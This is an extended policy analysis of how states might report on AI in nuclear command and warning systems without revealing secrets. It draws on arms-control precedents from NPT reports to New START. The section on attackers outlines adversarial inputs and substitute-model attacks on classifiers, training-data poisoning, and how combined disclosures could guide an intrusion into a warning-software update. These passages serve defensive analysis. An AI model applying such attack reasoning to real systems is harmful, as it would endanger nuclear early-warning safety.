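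A nil report can be hard to interpret. Andorra filed one on its military spending and explained that it has no armed forces, which is complete, true and useful. But the summary table also marks the returns from Kuwait and Liberia as nil, and both countries have armed forces and must spend money on them. A clerical error or the wrong choice of form would explain this at least as well as an attempt to hide spending. Both countries still count towards the total of 62 participants.

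Australia's entry gives a procurement figure that is presumably accurate, but readers can learn almost nothing from it about what the country bought. A nuclear-armed state could similarly fill a page of a report on AI with true statements about responsibility and oversight without mentioning any particular use.

A false report misleads its readers about something the form was supposed to reveal. The best-known case is the Soviet Union, which submitted returns in the first BWC exchanges in the late 1980s without disclosing its large secret programme to develop biological weapons. A Soviet scientist who defected in 1989 described the programme to British intelligence, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. As far as is publicly known, the forms played little part in exposing it.

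The early forms did not ask governments to admit breaking the treaty, so the Soviet returns were arguably incomplete rather than false. They would still have misled a reader who relied on them. An AI form would have the same problem if it asked only about the decision to launch, because a government could answer truthfully without mentioning its warning software.

False reports may be more common than the known cases suggest, because some may never be discovered. For arms transfers, the buyer's report can cast doubt on the seller's within a year. It took a defector to expose the Soviet programme, and it would probably take a defector or a leak to expose a false statement about software in a command post.

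### What to expect from reports on AI

Overall participation rates are a poor predictor of how nuclear-armed states would respond. A request to all 193 members might bring 60 to 110 replies, but most would come from governments with no nuclear command system to describe. Only nine governments have the information that Malta or Mexico wants, and two of them appeared in the 2025 budget compilation. By contrast, the largest arms exporters, which include several nuclear-armed states, report fairly consistently to the arms register.

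The difference may lie in how much sensitive information each request asks states to reveal. When the United States reports that it has delivered aircraft to a foreign buyer, the buyer already knows, and often the press does too, so telling UNODA reveals little. Information about AI in a warning network is much more sensitive, so a state's willingness to report arms sales is weak evidence that it would report on AI.

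Participation in BWC reporting grew after a slow start, but the recent growth seems to have come largely from governments that were willing to file and did not know how. The United States and Russia already have enough experts to write a page about their command systems, so if they don't write it, another workshop is unlikely to change their minds.

The institutional design of resolution 80/23 does not help either. The UN's advisory board found that reporting measures tend to lose participants when they stand alone, citing fluctuating participation in military budget reporting. They do better within a broader framework, but weaken if the agreement behind them collapses. The four regimes mostly fit this pattern. The biological forms belong to a treaty with its own support unit, the arms register draws on another treaty, and the budget request has neither advantage. Resolution 80/23 has even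 less support, since UNODA at least promotes the budget request.

Supplying a form, a deadline, a named recipient and two reminders a year would take fairly few resources. Past experience suggests that these would bring in some replies and make it clear which were missing, but not that they would make the replies informative. The gap in Albania's table and the puzzling nil returns reached the Assembly without comment, and UNODA would have even less expertise to question a statement about machine learning in a radar network.

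Other governments would have to question states about their reports. In the BWC poll, 77 per cent of the officials saw value in discussing one another's returns together, although few read them on their own. A yearly meeting where states could ask about AI reports might give officials a reason to read them, and there would at least be a record of which answers were vague.

The advisory board included voluntary declarations, incident notifications and common terminology among the measures states could adopt for new technologies. It expected these to stay incremental and non-binding for now, and warned that transparency alone is no longer enough to hold governments to account. Its final recommendations are due in June 2027. If the Assembly asks again before then and assigns someone to collect the answers, there is reason to hope that a few of the nine nuclear-armed states will submit short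 policy statements, probably with little detail about particular systems.

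## What nuclear-armed states have disclosed before

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states were missing from the UN's 2025 compilation of military budgets, but several of them have disclosed a good deal about their nuclear forces over the past forty years. They published some of this information and gave the rest only to a rival that reciprocated. These disclosures are probably a better guide to what these states might say about AI in command systems than their reports on tanks or laboratories, because the secrets involved are more similar.

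### National reports under the NPT

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the nuclear material of states without nuclear weapons, but the NPT assigns no one to check whether the nuclear-weapon States are moving towards disarmament. National reports have become the main way to judge their progress, as Hartwell explains in *Reporting Practices in the NPT* (2026), a brief for the British think tank BASIC. In 1995 the non-nuclear parties gave up some of their leverage by agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely, and they wanted regular reviews of progress in return.

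The 2010 review conference adopted by consensus a 64-point action plan that remains the main basis for reporting. Action 5 called on the nuclear-weapon States to report in 2014 on their steps towards disarmament. Action 20 asked all parties for regular reports, and action 21 encouraged the nuclear-weapon States to agree on a standard form. Japan, Australia and New Zealand had wanted the form to cover items including warhead numbers, delivery vehicles and stocks of fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium used to make weapons).

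Under French leadership, the P5 instead agreed on their own common reporting framework before a 2014 meeting. It has shared headings for disarmament, non-proliferation, peaceful nuclear energy and other matters, but requires no particular figure under any of them. China led the work on their glossary, which took about four years and defines 227 terms. The table draws on Hartwell's comparison of the reports the five submitted to the 2022 review conference.

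| State | Warheads | Fissile material | Policy on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Total stockpile | Quantities held and declared surplus | Deterrence policy, force posture and alert practices |
| United Kingdom | Upper limit | Halt in production, no quantities | Minimum deterrent, conditional promises to non-nuclear states |
| France | Upper limit | Halt in production, plants dismantled | Strictly defensive, with a possible single nuclear warning |
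| Russia | No national total | Halt in production, past conversion of enriched uranium | Detailed conditions for use |
| China | No figures | Past cuts in production, no quantities | No first use, unconditional promises to non-nuclear states |

All five filled in the section on doctrine, but only the United States gave a warhead count. Hartwell thinks the framework has lasted because it leaves each government free to choose. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of six non-nuclear states that includes Mexico, called the reports "inconsistent and patchy" and asked for baselines to measure progress against. Another group, the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, has proposed more detailed templates since 2011.

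Britain and France have since made their reports easier to use but have added little to them. In 2022 Britain cited 26 points of the action plan beside the passages that dealt with them. France handed out a document in 2025 that matched the points to sections of its report, and Britain added a similar annex in 2026. Readers can now see more quickly which commitments each report does not address.

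Britain published a draft of its report a year early and invited comments from other governments, academics and campaigners. *Transparency and Accountability* (Mukhatzhanova, 2026) credits Britain and France with leading on the issue and describes the United States as positive but less active. Russia saw no need to improve the existing arrangements, and China resisted regular discussion of the reports.

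China and Russia also wanted non-nuclear states in "nuclear alliances" to report on the role nuclear weapons play in their security. America's allies replied that this would create a third category of state, which the treaty does not recognise. This dispute was the main reason a preparatory meeting in 2025 failed to adopt a decision on reporting. The same dispute could easily arise over AI, since allies such as Denmark host parts of the American warning network.

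### What the 2026 review conference discussed

Early drafts of the 2026 conference's final document addressed human control of nuclear weapons. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) quotes the second revision, which called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" and for measures to reduce the risks from AI. The revision also urged the nuclear-weapon States to conclude agreements on notifications and data exchange.

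On 21 May, the day before the conference ended, its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a third revision that left all of this out. The nuclear-weapon States only had to "explore voluntary measures", and the text on AI was reduced to a mention of talks on the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies. The deletion is surprising because all five had already endorsed some form of human control in their own words. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five worked together to strip specific commitments from the text. The negotiations were private, though, so it is hard to tell which government objected to the wording on human control.

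The same revision added a proposal to give each nuclear-weapon State its own plenary session at every review conference, where other parties could question it about its national report. UNODA would have collected the questions and circulated them beforehand. Parties could have asked about warning software as well as warheads. Elbahtimy considered the proposal the most concrete in the draft. Resolution 80/23 assigns nobody a comparable task of collecting and circulating questions.

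The proposal was scaled back overnight. Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) describes a last draft that limited the sessions to the next review cycle, no longer called them interactive and moved them to a "private plenary". The draft did not define "private plenary", but the term probably meant that campaign groups and international organisations would be kept out.

The whole document then failed, mainly over a sentence about Iran. The United States insisted on stating that Iran can never "seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons, Iran refused, and Viet decided not to put the text forward. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the United States then proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported this, Russia rejected it, and China objected to picking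 one part out of a package.

Reporting therefore failed in May mostly for unrelated reasons, although the two governments that rejected the rescue attempt had also liked the idea of reporting least. The parties will hold their next preparatory meeting in 2028 and their next review conference in 2031. Until then, the non-nuclear states can keep asking for reports through the General Assembly. Japan's 2025 disarmament resolution, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), called for concrete data on arsenals and an "open explanation of national reports", and 147 states voted for it. In October 2026, a new version won 150 votes in the First Committee. China and Russia voted against it and the United States and France abstained, Jiji Press reported.

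### Warhead numbers

In 2010 the Obama administration declassified the size of the American nuclear stockpile, which was 5,113 warheads in September 2009, and published the stockpile's history back to 1962. *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Hartwell and Spilman, 2026) calls the published history unprecedented. The United States asked for nothing in return. Britain published a ceiling for its stockpile the same year, but Russia and China did not follow.

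The first Trump administration stopped the releases. The Biden administration resumed them in 2021 with a figure of 3,750 for September 2020, and published another in 2024. Anyone can compare the 2020 figure with the one from eleven years earlier and see that the stockpile fell by about a quarter. An enemy planning an attack would learn very little from these totals, because they do not show where the warheads are or how quickly crews could use them.

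Britain now discloses less about its nuclear arsenal than it once did. In its 2010 defence review, it said it had fewer than 160 operationally available warheads and no more than 225 altogether, and that it planned to cut the total further. In 2021 the government raised the ceiling to 260, the first increase since the Cold War (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2025). It also stopped publishing how many warheads were operational and how many warheads and missiles its submarines carried. Ministers argued that ambiguity would complicate an aggressor's calculations.

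Britain continued to publish the ceiling, which discloses less than a count because a limit of 260 would be consistent with owning either 200 warheads or 260. The UK government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025) nevertheless describes the country as transparent about its deterrent. It argues that this transparency is compatible with "deliberate ambiguity" about when, how and at what scale Britain might use nuclear weapons.

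Britain's arsenal is small, and at any time most of the warheads it could fire are on a single submarine at sea. Knowing how many are aboard would help Russia judge whether its missile defences could stop an attack. The American total doesn't help Russia in this way. Britain accepted the risk of publishing its figures in 2010, when relations with Russia were better, and withdrew them when relations worsened. No treaty prevented it from doing so. A government could retract a voluntary statement about AI just as easily, and would be most tempted to do so when other governments were most interested in it.

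### Civil plutonium

In 1997, Belgium, Britain, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland and the United States agreed on common guidelines for managing plutonium, which the IAEA published the next year as INFCIRC/549. The group included all of the P5. Each country promised to report the separated plutonium in its civil programme to the agency every year. Separated plutonium matters most because a state can make a bomb from it far more quickly than from plutonium still in spent fuel.

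The form has lines for plutonium in storage at reprocessing plants, in fuel factories, in finished fuel and elsewhere. Governments may round the amounts to the nearest 100 kilograms. The IAEA publishes the statements but does not audit them. Its inspectors do already check the material in countries such as Japan and Germany under other agreements. The guidelines do not cover military plutonium, but some governments have voluntarily disclosed more about it. Britain, for example, declared the total size of its fissile stocks in 1998.

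Most of the nine have filed regularly for more than twenty years. China's last known declaration reported about 41 kilograms of plutonium at the end of 2016. China was then building much larger plants to separate plutonium, and the American government and independent researchers have asked whether some of that plutonium might go into warheads. Japan's 2025 resolution called on all states that had promised these reports to "fulfil those commitments", without naming China.

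China may have stopped reporting for bureaucratic reasons, but the timing suggests that it found the form easy to complete while it had little to declare. Outsiders noticed that it had stopped because they expected a figure each year. If a government published a single policy on AI and never returned to the subject, there would be no missed report to alert them.

### Missile launches

Nuclear rivals have been most reliable about giving notice of missile launches. In May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area, and goes through the permanently staffed Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Neither government has to explain why it is testing the missile or what the missile can do.

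The exchange continued after the Soviet Union collapsed and, later, after relations nearly broke down over Ukraine. In June 2023, four months after Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, the two governments agreed to keep notifying each other of launches and major exercises, according to the Russian state news agency TASS.

Giving notice of a launch reveals very little, because the other side's satellites will detect it within minutes anyway. But the notice has to reach the people who monitor for launches. In January 1995 Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket after informing Russia, but the message did not get to the Russian radar crews, and the alarm went as far as President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

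More than 140 states, including the United States, Russia, Britain, France and India, have subscribed to the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary code that opened for signature in 2002. Subscribers notify Austria of their ballistic missile and space launches, and Austria passes the notices to the other subscribers. They also exchange yearly statements on their missile policies and the launches they carried out. The code does not cover cruise missiles and has no inspectors. China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have not joined.

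Two of the four give notice in other ways. Under a 2005 agreement, India and Pakistan give each other three days' warning of ballistic missile tests. China agreed with Russia in 2009 to exchange launch notices, and it told the United States in advance when it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. China publishes no warhead numbers, so its willingness to announce a launch suggests that a state gives up little by doing so.

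Satellites would detect a missile launch but not a change to warning software. Notice of a new AI model would be a larger concession than notice of a launch because it would give a rival information it did not already have.

### New START

The United States and Russia exchanged far more information under New START, a treaty in force from February 2011 to February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. Twice a year they exchanged databases of their strategic forces, and in between they had to notify each other of changes, such as a missile leaving its base for a repair plant.

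Each side could also make 18 inspections a year. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, inspectors arrived at short notice and chose one missile at the base, and the hosts then showed them its front end so they could check the number of warheads. The hosts could cover each re-entry vehicle, the casing that carries a warhead, to hide its design, but the inspectors had to be able to see how many there were and could compare that number with the one on the list.

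buzb.uz's *New START expires* gives totals of over 300 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications. The website is a weak source, but its first figure fits the rules. Two sides making 18 visits a year would have made 324 in the nine years before the pandemic halted inspections in 2020. The second figure works out at roughly 40 messages a week until 2023, which was enough to make the exchange a matter of office routine.

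A joint commission, which met from March 2011 until October 2021, handled questions about the data. Hartwell and Spilman cite American reports and Russian statements that each side used it to question the other's conduct. The commission also decided how much telemetry, the measurements a missile sends back during a test flight, the two governments would exchange. Telemetry was probably the most revealing technical information in the treaty, and the governments strictly limited what they shared. For 2011, each agreed to hand over data from only one launch.

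The public saw only a small part of this. The two governments gave each other the details in confidence and had to consult before releasing information from the database. They disclosed so much because each received the same in return and could detect false declarations by the other.

The arrangement depended on that balance. Russia postponed a meeting of the commission in November 2022 to protest American support for Ukraine, and President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending the treaty. According to TASS, he objected to American demands for inspections in Russia when Russian inspectors could not carry out theirs in the United States. Russia promised to stay within the numerical limits, but inspections did not resume and Russia stopped sharing data. The United States then stopped sharing its own.

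American officials soon knew less about Russia's compliance. They had been able to state that both sides met the limits by 2018, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that for 2024 they could say only that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" during parts of the year.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government apparently gave no formal answer before the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. That day Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations on one. At the NPT conference in the spring, Russia and China urged the United States to accept Putin's offer. The United States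 preferred talks that would include China, but China said it had no interest in them. The 1988 agreement on launches is separate from New START and has no end date.

### Who gives the order, and what happens before it

Most of what nuclear-armed states have disclosed so far concerns objects that can be counted or events with a date. New START had rules for thousands of details about missiles and bombers, but none about how either government decides whether a warning is real. This is probably because treaties limited missiles and bombers, so the parties needed to count them. Each side could also already see many of them from space, so an accurate list revealed less than it seemed to.

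There are exceptions, and some of them concern command. In its 2025 draft report, Britain states that only the Prime Minister can authorise the use of its nuclear weapons. It adds that its submarines on patrol are at several days' notice to fire and have not aimed their missiles at any state since 1994. Britain also told an NPT meeting, in its *Statement by the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*, that its weapons were not on "launch on warning" status, meaning it does not plan to fire as soon as sensors indicate an attack. France describes its control over nuclear use as exclusively political, and it is public knowledge that the US President has sole authority to order a nuclear strike.

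China and Russia are a different kind of exception, because both published more about when they would use nuclear weapons than about how many they had. China's view that transparency should vary with the size of a country's forces would explain why it releases its doctrine but withholds the size of its arsenal. China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first also brings it diplomatic credit, and other governments cannot verify the promise.

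In public documents, nuclear-armed states are quite willing to name the person who decides on nuclear use and to describe the circumstances in general terms. Deterrence gives them a reason to, since an enemy has to believe that somebody can give the order. States therefore don't always reveal numbers more readily than policy, though they did in the exchanges between Washington and Moscow, where each side could verify much of what it received.

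They say much less about what happens between the sensor and that person. In Britain, for example, each new Prime Minister writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters' existence is public, but their contents are secret, and officials destroy them unread when the Prime Minister leaves office. States would probably be similarly more willing to pledge human control over AI than to disclose how long an officer has to question a classifier's output.

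Some information about command software has come out through domestic scrutiny. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that a system for coordinating American nuclear forces ran on a 1970s IBM computer and used eight-inch floppy disks. Although the audit examined the cost of obsolete equipment across the government and was not meant to reassure other countries, it revealed more about the technology in an American command system than most national reports do. Few other nuclear-armed states have auditors who could publish such findings.

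The nearest precedent for telling a rival about faults in nuclear software dates from the end of 1999. American and Russian officials feared that computers unable to handle the year 2000 might produce a false missile warning or black out a screen. For about three weeks, Russian officers sat beside Americans at an air force base in Colorado and watched data from the American warning system, with a telephone line to Moscow. The Americans did not have to explain the system's code. The risk had a known date and threatened both countries equally, which made cooperation unusually easy to agree on. In June 2000 the two presidents signed an agreement to set up a permanent centre in Moscow for sharing warning data, but disputes over liability and taxes delayed the centre and it never opened.

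## What can be reported without revealing secrets

The Russian officers who sat in Colorado at the end of 1999 could see the American warning system's output without learning how its software worked. Governments classify many details of NC3 partly because they would help an attacker, so a government reporting on its AI would need a similar separation.

### How an attacker could use the details

An attacker who knows of a weakness can exploit it even in a system not connected to the internet. Wehsener and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges on an isolated Iranian network, and the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders entered American government networks through a supplier's software. In both cases the attackers had to know whose products the target used. If a government named the company that maintains its warning software, foreign intelligence services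 would know which company to break into, and contractors often have weaker defences than the armed forces they supply.

An attacker may also be able to deceive a model. Researchers have shown many times that small, deliberate changes to an input can make a deep-learning classifier give the wrong answer with high confidence. Someone with a copy of the model can try thousands of such changes without alerting its owner. Someone without a copy can train a substitute on similar data, and inputs that fool the substitute often fool the original too. The type of model and the source of its training data are therefore worth protecting even if the model itself never leaks. The danger to a missile-warning network may be smaller than these results suggest, because the heat of a rocket's exhaust is much harder to alter than an image file, but no government would want a rival to test its network this way.

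Someone who tampers with training data may benefit even without fooling the model, because commanders who suspect tampering may stop believing true warnings. Wehsener and colleagues call this a "liar's dividend." The players in their exercise already trusted advice from machines less than advice from people.

Response times are sensitive because an attacker could use them to calculate how much delay would prevent a launch. Suppose officers need four minutes to confirm a warning, the leader's conference takes six, and the order takes three to reach the missile silos. If the incoming missiles arrive after 15 minutes, the state has two minutes to spare. An attacker who knew these figures could work out that jamming one communications link for three minutes would keep the state's missiles in their silos until the strike hit. Without the figures, the attacker would have to guess, and a wrong guess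 would bring retaliation.

Not all secrecy is mainly for keeping information from attackers. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a memo in which the Pentagon blames its outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction". The memo concerns military information in general, but it is a reason to doubt that all secrecy about NC3 is necessary.

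### Uncertainty and deterrence

Governments also keep secrets because some uncertainty helps deter an attack. If Russian planners cannot tell how quickly American forces would recognise a strike, they have to allow for a fast response. Britain reasoned similarly when it stopped publishing its number of operational warheads. A state with poor warning software has the most to lose from an honest report, because the report would reveal that a surprise attack might work.

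Rivals who know nothing about a state's automation may assume the worst. Su and colleagues think fear of being left behind could push a state to automate its nuclear forces further or adopt a launch-on-warning posture. Fear of missing a stealthy attack could have the same effect. Something similar happened with missiles in the late 1950s, when the Soviet Union concealed how few long-range missiles it had and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about them. Some American estimates ran to hundreds, but the true number in 1961 was a handful. The United States built a large missile force partly in response, so after a few years of apparent strength the Soviet Union faced a much bigger arsenal.

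Secrecy can also be self-defeating. Soviet leaders did not tell the United States about Perimeter, so American planners could hardly have taken it into account when considering a strike on Moscow.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. Deterrence can benefit when an enemy is unsure how a state would respond to an attack, but it gains much less from the enemy's doubt about whether faulty software might start a war when there has been no attack. A government could report that no software can release a weapon, and say who checks this, while keeping its response times secret.

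The seven governments that have promised some form of human control would lose little by explaining the promise. A government might want rivals to fear that it could lose control in a crisis. The economist Thomas Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". By promising human control, these seven have already given up most of that threat where machines are concerned.

### Disclosures in order of sensitivity

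The table ranks eight kinds of information from least to most sensitive. The order is a judgement and would change with a report's wording and the size of a state's forces.

| Information | What other governments could learn | What an attacker could gain | Suitable audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| General policy | What the state promises and how it defines its terms | Almost nothing | Everyone |
| Prohibited uses | What AI may never do | Little, if the list is general | Everyone |
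| Review procedure | Who approves software and who can stop it | Little, without names or dates | Everyone |
| Categories of function | Which steps from sensor to order involve AI | Some guidance on where to spy | Everyone, in broad terms |
| Incidents | Whether safeguards worked in practice | A good deal before repair, less afterwards | An affected rival first, the public later |
| Named systems | Which budgets and audits to follow | Likely targets and suppliers | Everyone, for some systems |
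| Performance data | How reliable a system is | What the system tends to miss | A rival that reciprocates, or nobody |
| Model details | Little that most foreign ministries could use | A way to practise deceiving the model | Nobody outside the state |

A state can safely publish its policies and definitions because an attacker can do little with them. In June 2026 the United States published a definition of "controllability" for AI in its national security agencies, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. The definition applies to both warning software and drones, and it does not help an enemy against either.

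A prohibition reveals more as it becomes more specific. A state can safely rule out software that sends a launch order without a human instruction. But if it also ruled out AI in radar processing and did not mention satellites, a reader might reasonably conclude that it used AI for satellites.

A government could report that its review procedures require engineers who did not build a system to test it, a senior official to approve it, and operators to practise overruling it. States such as Malta or Mexico would learn considerably more from this than from a promise of human control. The government could withhold the testers' names and the date of the next approval, which would add little reassurance but be valuable to a spy.

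The first difficult case is reporting which functions a state uses AI for. A report that AI helps to sort early-warning data but has no part in composing launch orders would settle much of the argument about what the state means by human control. A hostile intelligence service could also use it to decide where to concentrate its efforts. The United States evidently accepts this risk when the functions are described in general terms, since its nuclear commander named such uses to Congress in 2025.

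Performance data is much more dangerous to publish, even as a single average. Suppose a classifier misses only one missile launch in 200, but most of the misses happen when the sun is low and the satellites face the glare. An attacker who learned this would launch at dawn. Publishing the average would prompt rivals to look for such a pattern. A government can avoid this by reporting that a system passed a test and describing the test, without giving the score. The description would still have to leave out the conditions in which the testers expected the system to fail.

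Incidents are hard to rank because their sensitivity changes with time. A fault that an attacker could exploit may be useless to them once engineers repair it. But a new version of an AI model can still have the old weakness, since engineers often train it on much of the same data.

### When harmless items add up

A government can reveal a secret by publishing several facts that are not sensitive on their own. Suppose a state reports to the UN that it uses machine learning to sort early-warning data. Its budget shows that one company has a contract for warning software. That company's engineers present a conference paper on adapting a freely available image-recognition model to infrared images. A year later, the state adds to its report that a safety board reviews all warning software each March, before the annual update.

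Each item is harmless on its own, and advocates of transparency would welcome three of them. But an attacker who combines them learns which company to infiltrate, which model to practise on, and which month to get a corrupted file into the update.

The American executive order on classified information addresses this problem by allowing officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that the separate items do not. A foreign ministry drafting a UN report would therefore need someone to compare the draft with everything else the government and its contractors have published. This slow work may explain terse reports better than bad faith does.

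Rivals will certainly make the comparison. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told the intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten the United States. Any Russian or Chinese report on AI in nuclear command would presumably go straight to the analysts doing this work.

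Repeated reports are riskier than a single one because readers can compare them. If a state gives the same answer about early warning for four years and a different one in the fifth, readers can tell roughly when it installed something new. This helps other governments track changes, but it also helps an attacker, because operators are still learning how the new system behaves. An attacker would learn less about the timing from a report that covers a whole year without dating the change.

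### What the United States has made public

American practice is the best evidence that a state can be partly open about these subjects. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a memorandum on AI in national security, known as NSM-25, and a public framework of rules for the agencies that would apply it. Among other things, the framework prohibited agencies from using AI in a way that removed a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions on nuclear use. It also required agencies to make a yearly inventory of their high-impact uses of AI and send it to the President's national security adviser. The government published the rules but not the inventories, a division close to the one in the table.

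The framework no longer appears to be in force. Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. He gave officials 90 days to issue a new policy, with its own reporting requirements, and a classified annex. That deadline passed on 3 September. The White House does not appear to have published the new policy, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contains a nuclear prohibition. The public part of the memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons.

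Observers disagree about how much has changed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, criticises the memorandum in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) places it among the signs of a more careful approach. Nguyen and Horowitz are also less alarmed in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, and Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds "more continuity than change". His view has some support on nuclear weapons, because the clause on human action in the defence authorisation act and the promise in the 2026 national report both survive. But the public has lost the only document that included a nuclear rule in instructions to agencies.

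The replacement might be fairly open. Trump asked for it to match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate, and those agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. He also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI, which officials may publish "where appropriate". Published methods would be especially useful for a UN report, because a government could then name the standard its warning software had met.

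The Pentagon has also published a review procedure. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires named senior offices to approve some weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Trump ordered a revision of this directive too, so the details may have changed. Horowitz suggests using the revision to make the text easier for the public to understand, since it has attracted so much attention for an internal document.

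Public budget documents already disclose a good deal about nuclear command systems. In April 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the United States would spend 79 billion dollars over ten years on modernising nuclear command, communications and early-warning systems. The Pentagon's budget requests name many of the satellites and aircraft involved. However, an outsider would struggle to find out from these documents which programmes include machine learning and what it does there.

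The United States has even published accounts of faults in its missile warning system fairly soon after they occurred. In November 1979 a test scenario got into the live system and displayed a large Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings. By October 1980 Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater had published a report on the failures, which disclosed that over 18 months there had been about 150 false indications serious enough for officers to assess them as a possible attack. The following year the government's auditors published a study, *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (NORAD is the command that ran the system.)

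Nothing suggests that the Soviet Union gained a military advantage from these reports. The senators gave a total and explained the causes after engineers had dealt with the worst faults, and they included nothing an attacker could use to produce a false alarm. But the press already knew about the largest alarms, so the government risked less by reporting them than it would by reporting a fault that nobody had noticed.

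Reviews of nuclear fail-safes, the arrangements that prevent accidental or unauthorised use, have been less open. A commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, carried one out between 1990 and 1992, and Congress ordered another in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022. The US government has acknowledged both reviews but released little about what they found. Without revealing a weakness, a state could still usefully report that it had commissioned an independent review of its command software, when the reviewers finished, and whether it had accepted their recommendations.

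### Counterparts elsewhere

Britain probably has the closest equivalent. In November 2024 its defence ministry published a directive on dependable AI, known as JSP 936, which explains how staff must assess the risks of AI projects and who is responsible for them. Britain also promised political control over nuclear weapons in the 2022 strategy, so outsiders can read both a policy and part of a review procedure. However, the directive covers defence in general, and Britain does not appear to have published a list of prohibited uses in nuclear command.

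The other seven nuclear-armed states do not seem to have a public counterpart either. Some may have internal rules that are just as strict, but foreign governments have no way of knowing. This is the gap that a report to the UN could fill most easily, because the information is in the first three rows of the table.

### "Without prejudice to national security"

In resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly invited nuclear-weapon States to inform others about their policies "without prejudice to national security". A phrase like this is probably necessary, because without it a defence ministry's lawyers could object that any report might commit the government to answering follow-up questions about classified systems. The phrase allows an official to report the first three kinds of information and decline to discuss the rest.

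A government can also use the phrase to omit everything. France, for example, could tell an NPT meeting only that it had a policy and that security prevented it from saying more, and nobody would learn whether it used AI in early warning.

The Arms Trade Treaty has a narrower exception. Its parties may leave commercially sensitive or national security information out of their yearly reports, but they must still submit them. The resolution only urges governments to inform others, so a government could cite security as its reason for sending nothing.

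The Department of Homeland Security, the American agency for border and domestic security, recently adopted a similarly broad exception. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes a revised directive under which the department's chief AI officer can waive any of its requirements, including its bans on particular uses. The officer must consult other officials and document the reasons, and cannot waive the law. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, said that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He objected that the waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date.

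All three objections apply to the wording in resolution 80/23, which does not even require written reasons. Trump's memorandum has a tighter security exception. It allows agencies to keep working with companies that repeatedly break the memorandum's policies, but each exception can last at most a year, and the agency head must report it in writing to two presidential assistants within 30 days. The sponsors of the UN resolution could adopt the time limit and the written record without asking anyone to reveal a secret.

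With a tighter exception, the sponsors would lose no votes from the nuclear-armed states, which withheld their support anyway. They might lose votes from allies of those states, such as Australia, and would have to ask them.

### Four ways to narrow the exception

Suppose a classifier in a state's warning network misidentified a satellite launch as a missile launch last spring, and officers noticed the error within a minute. The state is willing to report the error to the UN but does not want the report to help an attacker.

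The reporting form could put a "withheld" box beside each question and require the state to answer, declare that it has nothing to report, or tick the box. The form for yearly reports under the Arms Trade Treaty already includes a question about whether a government has withheld sensitive data, but a single answer for the whole report does not show which facts are missing. American freedom of information law is more exact, because an agency that deletes part of a document must normally mark where it did so and cite the legal exemption.

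Ticking the "withheld" box can itself reveal information. If a state declared no incidents for three years and ticked "withheld" in the fourth, readers would infer that something had happened. American law addresses this problem by letting agencies leave a deletion unmarked when marking it would do harm. In a UN report, a state could protect itself by ticking "withheld" for incidents every year, whether or not it had any. Readers would then learn nothing about incidents, but they would know that the state had refused to answer and could ask why it had refused when its rivals had not. If each refusal expired after a year, the state would have to decide again whether to withhold.

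A confidential annex would let the state describe the spring incident only to selected readers. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons handles secret declarations under rules for marking documents and limits on which staff may see them. UNODA would need similar arrangements, and an annex open to all 193 members would soon reach every intelligence service that wanted it. Sending the annex to only one or two rivals would be safer, but that would be a private exchange of the kind the research institutes favour. Officials might also move material into the annex that they could have published. Governments already restrict about two-thirds of their returns under the Biological Weapons Convention, although the form's questions are far less sensitive.

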